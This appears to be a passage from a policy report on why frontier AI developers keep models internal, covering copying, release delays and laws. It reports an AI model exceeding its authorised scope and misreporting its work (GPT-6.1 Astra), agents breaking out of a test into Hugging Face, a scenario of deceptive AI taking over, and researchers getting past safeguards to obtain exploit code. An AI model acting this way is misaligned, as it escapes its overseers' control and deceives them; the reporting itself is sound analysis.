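A high price reserves scarce chips for the customers who value the model most, but it barely deters copying. At the output price of Claude Opus 5, MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would have cost $2.5 million. At ten times that price, they would have cost $25 million, less than a fifth of the $142 million MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Ordinary customers are more likely than copiers to leave over a high price. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes growing pressure on OpenAI from cheaper models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.8.

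Rate limits also help share out chips, but they don't stop copying, because the accounts that Anthropic reported averaged only about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks. A cap low enough to stop them would have driven away many of Anthropic's best customers. The company instead looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which burdens honest users in those groups.

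Hiding a model's reasoning protects what is probably the most valuable training data, although the student model in OpenAI's experiment didn't always do better when trained on the exact reasoning. Hiding it also removes one way for customers to check how the model reached its answer, and copyists can partly get around it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to look at finished answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to them, and Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

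Selling only to selected customers prevents most would-be copyists from using the model. OpenAI did this briefly with GPT-6 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI had rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities as critical, so the restriction probably had little to do with copying.

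Over a longer period, this choice loses the developer a lot of revenue. Ball notes that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. If Anthropic had only a hundred customers, each would have to pay $450 million to $640 million a year to cover its $450 billion of cloud agreements. A few very large companies might pay that much, but a hundred would not.

A developer could instead sell its model for ordinary work and forbid customers from using it for frontier AI research. This would protect its research lead while keeping most of its sales, although it would lose other AI developers as customers, some of them large. The ban would be hard to enforce because an agent that speeds up a training program does much the same work as one that speeds up a weather forecast, so a filter strict enough to block the first would often block the second. Anthropic's existing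 ban on sales to Chinese companies is simpler to apply, yet resellers got around it, in one case with a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the best test of whether investors will fund a developer that releases nothing. SSI said it wouldn't release any product until it had developed superintelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. The Decoder reported that within months it was raising $2 billion more at over six times that valuation, though it still had no product and hadn't said how it would make money.

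When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself. He also argued that SSI was less short of compute than it looked. It had raised $3 billion by then, and although its rivals had raised much more, they had set aside much of their compute for inference and needed large staffs to build and sell products. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI only partly support him, because the company spent around $8 billion on compute in 2025, excluding inference. Sutskever's better argument is that new ideas don't need the largest computers. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips.

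SSI has since decided that it needs more compute. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in the company and access to new chips that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. It-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*, citing people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg, puts the stake at about $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, although the $3 billion it had already raised and NVIDIA's reported stake add up to $8 billion.

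Investors will put billions of dollars into a developer with no product, at least when a researcher as famous as Sutskever runs it. But they haven't yet put in enough to match a frontier company's spending. SSI's $7 billion would have paid for about nine weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Some of SSI's backers also have a reason to invest that ordinary investors lack, because Nvidia and Google supply chips to AI companies. Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's processors.

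SSI's commitment to releasing nothing has also softened. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when asked in November 2025 whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He liked being insulated from what he called the rat race of the market, but said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and people might need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. The July announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". A month later, Globes reported that investors were thought to be pressing for a product and that one of them, Gavin Baker of Atreides, expected SSI's first language model within days. SSI does not appear to have launched one by early December.

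### When release stops paying

A developer can more easily keep its best model to itself if investors will replace the income it gives up. In the two-year example, Elm needed $13.2 billion from investors in the second year to match Dogwood's research, while Dogwood needed $10 billion. The more a competitor earns from customers, the more a company without sales has to raise to keep up, and the competitor can also show investors its revenue.

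A company that is already rich has more freedom to hold back a model. Anthropic's market value settled at around $1.3 trillion after its listing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At that price, it could raise $65 billion by issuing new shares worth 5% of the company. Its founders also control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders couldn't force it to release a model. But they could sell their shares, and the share price depends largely on the revenue they expect.

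A large lead makes a withheld model more useful for research and harder for rivals to match, but it also means the developer could charge more for the model if it released it. The lead favours withholding most when the developer can sell a distilled student that is still better than anything its rivals offer. For example, if the student is four months behind its teacher and the nearest rival is six months behind, the student is still the best model customers can buy. If the rival narrows the gap to three months, the developer has to release the teacher or start losing customers.

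Because models are easy to copy, developers as a group have a reason to withhold their best ones, but a developer acting alone has much less reason to. If four companies have similar models and one stops selling, followers can train on the outputs of the other three companies' models, and those three companies also gain its customers. Withholding protects a developer against copying only when its model is well ahead of every model on sale, or when its competitors withhold theirs too.

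## How far ahead are internal models, and what has delayed their release?

Keeping a model internal gives a developer an advantage only while the model is better than anything rivals can buy. The internal-public gap is the lead that a developer's best internal model has over its best public one. It can be measured as the number of months from first internal use to public release, or as the difference between the two models' scores on the same tests.

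### Months and benchmark points

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use, it released Claude Fable 5, which performs about as well or better. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from late June, describes Mythos as unreleased after "4 months and counting". All three counts are defensible because each measures the wait for a different event.

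The capability measure gives a different picture. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its published chart puts Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at roughly 153 and Mythos Preview at roughly 161. Dividing that lead by the usual pace of progress converts it into time:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so an 8-point lead equaled about six months of progress. Since Claude Opus 4.5, they had gained 28.8 points a year, and at that rate the same lead equals just over three months. But the faster rate includes the jump to Mythos Preview, so the three-month estimate may understate the lead.

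The two measures can disagree because the calendar tracks how long a lead lasts and the index tracks how large it is. If the early version of Mythos Preview was nearly as good as the final one, Anthropic was already months ahead of its customers on the day staff got access. By contrast, OpenAI kept Voice Engine internal for over a year, but a speech generator adds little to a company's lead in general capability.

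A developer can also get more out of a model than its customers do. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes an offhand guess that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their models as ordinary users do. A team that can make a thousand attempts at each problem will solve some that a customer with one attempt won't, even if both use the same model.

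### Why testing alone produces a gap

A developer that wants to release every model immediately still has to test it first. If it finishes a better model every three months and tests each one for two months, it will have a better model internally than publicly two-thirds of the time. If research speeds up and it finishes a better model every two months, it will always have a better model internally, even though its release policy hasn't changed.

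When progress is faster, each month of testing also leaves public models further behind internal ones. A two-month wait amounts to about 2.6 points of progress at 15.5 points a year and 4.8 points at 28.8. Fable 5 was released 105 days after Mythos Preview's first internal use, a much shorter wait than GPT-4's six months. But if METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, those 105 days covered about as much progress as seven months would have before.

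Compute doesn't explain most of the delay before release. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The search included automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Ten thousand A100s could run those attacks in about three days. The rest of the time goes to human testing, fixing the problems found and testing the fixes.

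Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Internal use can therefore make the eventual release safer. It also gives developers a plausible reason to delay release, and outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the delay was necessary.

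### The documented cases

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Access outside the company | Main stated reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025 | Not sold under its own name; later GPT models succeeded it | Experimental research model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Partners from 7 April; its successor Fable 5 reached the public on 9 June | Misuse in cyberattacks |
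| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Public on 9 June, withdrawn on 12 June, restored on 1 July | Government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Partners on 26 June, public from 9 July 2026 | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | In stages from early September 2026 | Cybersecurity and alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Shelved in September; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Failed alignment tests |
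| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training finished in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | None known |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Training finished in August–September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | None known |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Training finished in September–October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | None known |

These are the cases that companies or journalists chose to publicise, and all of them come from two developers. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers don't appear to have published comparable dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it examined the risk from agents inside the companies, not the time before release.

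The olympiad model is the least informative case. OpenAI got the publicity by announcing the result, without serving the model to anyone. A system that works on one problem for hours may have been too expensive to sell, or unfinished. No public evidence shows that OpenAI held it back because it was especially useful for research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, the document describing a model's abilities and test results, for a model it was not selling.

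Outside experts took the danger seriously, though some of them had a commercial interest in it. The Decoder reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks first predicted that attackers would have comparable capabilities within six months, then said the timetable had "accelerated significantly". In the same article, The Decoder says that Anthropic, by describing its model as too dangerous to release, was using a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2.

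The cost of serving the model may have contributed to the delay. A Hacker News thread titled *System Card* quotes Anthropic's price for partners as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. Price is not a direct measure of serving cost, but if the model needed close to five times as many chips per token, Anthropic could not have served it widely during a shortage.

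Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 suggests that a chip shortage alone wouldn't have kept Mythos Preview off the market. Anthropic was short of chips for Fable 5 too, and it rationed access. When the model came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it for one week, and after that they had to buy credits. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview too, or charged the public what it charged its partners.

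The security explanation also fits the work Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set its filters to block many harmless requests, knowing this would annoy customers. Anthropic would have had little reason to do either if it were looking for an excuse to keep the model to itself.

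Anthropic still restricts the version with fewer safeguards. It released Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2 in November, and still warns on the Mythos 5.2 product page that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks.

### What the US government did

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use as well as sales.

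The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

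Outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, so the public knew its legal basis only from Anthropic's description, which referred to "national security authorities".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model.

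Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House asked, but did not order, the company to release it first to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began 13 days later, on 9 July, after the administration had approved it.

Neither company wanted these delays. OpenAI complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", and Anthropic began restoring access the day after the controls ended. But the episode may lengthen later gaps between internal use and public release, because Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

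### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's critical cybersecurity rating. TechSpot reported that the company was also reacting to an attack by its own agents on organisations including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The staged release began in early September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported Altman as saying that meeting the company's safety and alignment standards had taken "some extra time".

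OpenAI slowed its own research in the same weeks, pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said that some halted research jobs could resume only under new controls and that others needed further changes. It probably would not have stopped its own experiments if it were holding Astra back to get ahead in research.

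GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done.

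NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. This improvement may be connected to the faults. OpenAI said in its July account of long-running models that persistence gives a model more chances to do things nobody wanted.

The only public evidence for the failed tests is Jain's statements and the Journal's reporting, but the explanation is plausible because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it. A company about to hold its annual developer conference would rather announce a new model than say that the model was deceptive. The faults also would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra more attractive for internal use, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad research assistant too.

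OpenAI also lost fairly little by shelving the model. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade.

### The models METR saw at Anthropic

METR referred to three unreleased Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Model 2 had therefore been complete for at least three months when METR published its assessment on 5 November. Staff may have used it for longer if they started before its training ended.

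These models seem to be ahead of the public ones, since counting them raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. They also make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in otherwise normal progress, which, as thezvi points out, a sceptic could argue from the public models alone. But the revision concerns the speed of progress and is small compared with METR's margin of error, so we can't use it to work out how many points or months ahead the internal models are.

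It isn't clear whether customers have since received any of them. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, between a few weeks and two and a half months after Model 4 was complete. That would be an ordinary testing period if Fable 5.2 is Model 4, but outsiders can't match METR's codenames to products. Mathur later reported that Anthropic had postponed its next model to January, and Scripps News attributed the company's pause in releases to safety.

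A developer can also skip a release because a better model is nearly ready. Anthropic finished these three models within about four months. If each release needs two months of testing and work on safeguards, a team halfway through preparing Model 2 might reasonably drop it for Model 3. Model 2 would then never be released, even though nobody had decided it was too dangerous or too useful to release.

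Anthropic was holding models back long before AI did much of the company's research. METR's data include one such model from 2022, when Anthropic did not yet have a public product.

### How small might the gap be?

In June 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "our strongest model yet". Developers say much the same at most launches and usually mean the strongest model they have announced, so the claim doesn't show that OpenAI had nothing better internally. GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks later, so OpenAI was probably already training some version of it. Measuring the gap would require comparing the best internal model with the best public one on a given date, and developers don't routinely publish that comparison.

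Anthropic's releases are better evidence of a small gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share an underlying model. People using Fable 5 for accounting or ordinary programming therefore got nearly what Anthropic's selected partners got, and the differences were mainly in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff might still have had a newer model, but in June the company was not reserving this generation for itself.

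A competitor can also close the gap by releasing a comparable model to the public. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol became available to the public on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview and 135 days after Anthropic's staff did. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the test, compared with Sol's 78.5%, although OpenAI trained the public version to refuse to write working exploits.

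ExploitBench is only one test, and it measures the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Still, if Sol's score is a fair guide, Anthropic's lead over the whole market in this area lasted three to five months, and keeping the model restricted for another year wouldn't have preserved it.

The gap may be wider for AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research. Where those safeguards work, a customer and an Anthropic researcher can use the same model but get very different amounts of help building the next one. An index of general model ability would not show this difference.

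### Has any developer kept a model because research paid more?

None of the documented cases is a convincing example of a developer choosing internal use over a profitable release. That would require a model that had passed its safety tests, that customers would pay far more for than it cost to serve, and that the developer still kept for its own research. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its safety tests. Anthropic gave paying partners access to Mythos Preview within six weeks and released a comparable model to the public as soon as it had built safeguards for that model. The government caused the June delays to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

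Anthropic's Models 2 to 4 come closest to showing that a company delayed release to benefit from using its models internally. Anthropic was short of chips, and its staff were using unreleased models that they believed made them many times as productive. Selling those models would have taken computing capacity away from that work and might have helped rivals speed up. Anthropic therefore benefited from the delay, but that doesn't establish why it delayed. Testing, the approach of a better model and the company's call for a slowdown could each explain why it hadn't released the models by early November.

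Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision. Restricting Mythos Preview kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but it also saved scarce chips, gave partners a reason to pay a high price, and signaled that Anthropic had an extraordinary model. The company would have gained these benefits even if everyone involved cared only about security. Similarly, a safeguard against using Claude for frontier AI research may slow a dangerous race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead.

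In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report on both safety and commercial grounds, describing the causes of the speed-up as "commercially sensitive". Either reason would have been enough, so it's impossible to tell from the redactions which mattered more.

Decisions in which the two interests conflict are more revealing. OpenAI gave up research time when it paused its largest training run, and Anthropic gave up some customers' goodwill when it set Fable 5's filters to block harmless requests. A purely commercial strategy would have avoided both losses, at least in the short run. Outsiders would have much more reason to suspect a developer that called a model too dangerous to sell but let its own agents use it with few precautions.

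## What does a wide gap mean for safety, and how do laws affect it?

While a developer holds a model back, criminals can't use it, but nobody else outside the company can examine it either. People who work on AI safety disagree about which matters more, largely because some expect the worst harm to come from a developer's customers and others expect it to come from inside the company.

### The case for delay

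When a developer releases a model to the public, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and install them on every affected machine. Giving defenders the model first allows them time to do this, which was Anthropic's aim in offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. METR thinks developers rely too heavily on testing before release, but even it accepts that such testing can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

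*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures essay that mostly argues against the strategy, describes its most ambitious version, in which developers never release a frontier model to the public, so defenders always have much better models than attackers. According to the essay, this might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, but developers would lose a great deal of revenue and need lasting discipline. If one developer released a frontier model after two years of holding back, the public would have to adapt to two years of progress at once.

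One developer's delay also protects people only until another developer releases a comparable model. OpenAI took about three months to release one comparable to Mythos Preview, so a hospital that takes six months to update its systems would still have been exposed.

The case for delay depends on the type of danger. The essay suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security. However, training a model to refuse dangerous biology questions hampers few defenders, while a model that won't look for software flaws is little help to the people fixing them. Refusals can therefore replace some of the delay more easily in biology than in computer security.

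### The case against delaying only release

The essay is mainly about two possible catastrophes, in which either an AI system with unintended goals or a small group of people using AI takes control of society. Its argument starts with a company that uses each model internally to build a better one, until it has a model that could take control if released. The essay argues that the company's crucial decision came before the question of release, when it let AI run its research, because the dangerous model's goals depend on the model that built it.

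In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals the company didn't intend. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after anyone could have intervened usefully.

A company could in principle keep testing such a model and never release it. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, because the model might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre its opponents politically or escape. Competitors would also pressure the company to release something so useful. These objections concern systems far better than people at deception and persuasion, so they apply less strongly to the models now on sale.

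A wide gap causes problems well before that point. The public and most officials underestimate how fast AI is improving, a few people control the strongest models, and outside safety researchers have to study older ones. A developer could give selected researchers and officials early access, but according to the essay, this would miss most of the benefits of a public release, because people see how capable a model is when it is widely used.

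According to the essay, delaying release probably helps limit misuse for weeks or months, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely, though not certain, to do harm in the longer run. Release also helps other AI developers, which the author considers plausibly the biggest downside because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and the leading developer has less time to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits of release are larger, but gives no estimate.

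As a remedy, the essay suggests blocking customers from using the model for frontier AI research. This would also block some of the outside safety research that release is supposed to help, because safety researchers run training experiments too.

Releasing a model also doesn't by itself make its internal use safer, because the company's agents can go on running its research with as few restrictions as before. Release helps only if outsiders learn something from the public model and then persuade the company or a government to act. A reader commenting on the essay drew the more direct conclusion that developers should delay development and internal use, and the essay's subtitle makes an exception for developers that do. The essay also accepts that delaying release might be a step towards delaying development and internal use. OpenAI did slow its own research while holding back GPT-6 Astra.

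### Risks that begin before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before sale works well for cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger the customer, whereas a frontier model can harm people who have never used it, even before its release.

Theft is the clearest example. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by closing the service, and stop employees by ending internal access, but the parameters still exist. A thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. METR therefore compares developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses their results.

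METR also objects to secrecy itself. Some image generators can produce realistic pictures of almost any scene once their safeguards are removed. People who know this can treat suspicious photographs with more care, but if only the developer knows, anyone who gets hold of the model can deceive the public more easily.

Outsiders learn about a released model from users' complaints, journalists, competitors and researchers, such as those at Amazon who tested Claude Fable 5. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces none of this information, so regulators can't independently find out that it exists, what it can do or what the company uses it for. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit trial plans before testing begins.

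Release doesn't fill all of these gaps. Customers can test how capable the public version is, but they learn little about how a version without safeguards behaves when it can edit the company's code and start training runs. They depend on the company to report that. After two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

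### What three laws require

California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier models. California's and the EU's are already in force.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the developer builds, deploys or runs them at least partly in New York | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
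| Duty at release | Publish a report, including risk assessments | Same | Give the AI Office a detailed model report (Code) |
| Duty during internal use | Risk summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | Risk summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months | Unsettled for models never sold |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a covered model's life (Code) |
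| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under both state laws, the risk assessments and quarterly summaries apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The release report is therefore required when a developer gives a model to partners for their own work, but not when it sends the model to outside testers. A developer gains nothing under this law by choosing a limited release over a public one.

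SB 53 also covers models that no outsider can use. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and for protecting unreleased parameters from theft. It must also review its safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53 among the laws that could delay release, but mentions only the report required at release, which makes the law seem more focused on public release, and less on internal use, than it is.

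These internal duties are fairly weak. Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines "extensively", and that officials receive summaries without the underlying test results or any independent way to check them. The summaries are due every three months, so if staff use a model for ten weeks before its release, customers could read about its risks before the next summary reaches the state. California also lets developers propose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York a different schedule needs the office's agreement.

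Both states' incident rules treat the theft of model parameters as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a foreign government could steal an unreleased model and the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

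The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement every two years. Because the rule covers development, it applies before a model is released. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials can use it to find whom to question but not to learn which models the company has.

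The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text includes the internal-use duties that Kwon and Casper described in January.

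Pistillo writes that whether the EU Act covers purely internal use "remains an open question". The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but an explanatory recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model would bring the model under the Act.

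A developer could reply that the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify as scientific research. Their argument is about internal use in the EU, so an American company whose staff use a model only in California would have another defence.

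The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a covered model's life. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it but Meta hasn't. A signatory must submit a detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market. If it never sells the model, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

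The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than either state. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. The same article reports that recent amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, which doesn't affect general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The subjects listed in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* include security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, but not internal use.

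### Does a rule at release encourage secrecy?

A developer that has already trained a model and is using it internally can compare the two options this way:

gain from release = added revenue − value of the research displaced − cost of duties triggered by release

Legal duties triggered by training or internal use don't make secrecy cheaper than release, because the developer has to meet them whether or not it sells the model. They may still discourage it from training the model or slow down internal use. Duties triggered by release do make secrecy cheaper, which is why Kwon and Casper worry that the most capable systems could stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest.

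Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. It would require developers of very large models to give the government code, data and parameters on request. It would also ban them from deploying a model without complying, but that ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. So a company could use a model internally for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, without triggering the ban.

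The fines under the state laws are too small to matter much. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. Even a fine of 3% of turnover, or roughly $1 billion, would equal less than six days' revenue.

Compliance costs could still lead a developer to release models less often. Suppose customers would pay $250 million a month more for a model that is a month more advanced. The developer loses more revenue the longer it waits between releases, but pays the cost of compliance less often. The best interval is:

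months between releases = √(2 × cost per release ÷ monthly revenue from one month of progress)

If compliance costs $20 million per release, the best interval between releases is about 12 days. Frontier developers don't finish models that often, so the cost wouldn't delay releases. Compliance would have to cost $500 million per release for the best interval to be two months. The objection that release brings in far more than compliance costs is therefore right for a successful model under the existing state laws.

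A mandatory wait for approval widens the gap much more than a reporting requirement does. If regulators take two months to approve a model, the public model will be at least two months behind the internal one, however profitable release would be. SB 53 imposes no such wait, because the developer can publish its report on the day of release. A bill under negotiation in the Senate might create one. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators want federal power to block models as well as a duty of care for AI companies. Such a power could prevent serious misuse, but unless it also covered internal use, the company could keep using a model that the government thought too dangerous for customers.

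Release duties influence developers more when release brings in little extra money. In the earlier distillation example, selling the large teacher model instead of its smaller student earned only $15 million more, so a $20 million compliance cost would justify withholding the teacher. The state laws may also favour the student directly. They count the operations used to train and modify a model, but don't mention those used to train its teacher. The hypothetical student in the earlier calculations needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations even with full pre-training, so on a plain reading a developer could sell it without a release report. The developer would still have to give the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally.

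Publicity may also deter developers from releasing a model more than the cost does. The state laws require a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but let it report risks from internal use confidentially. A company with an alarming assessment can therefore avoid bad publicity by not releasing the model. Officials could remove part of this advantage by publishing some of what the reports on internal use contain, though companies might then write those reports less frankly.

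### Outside evaluators

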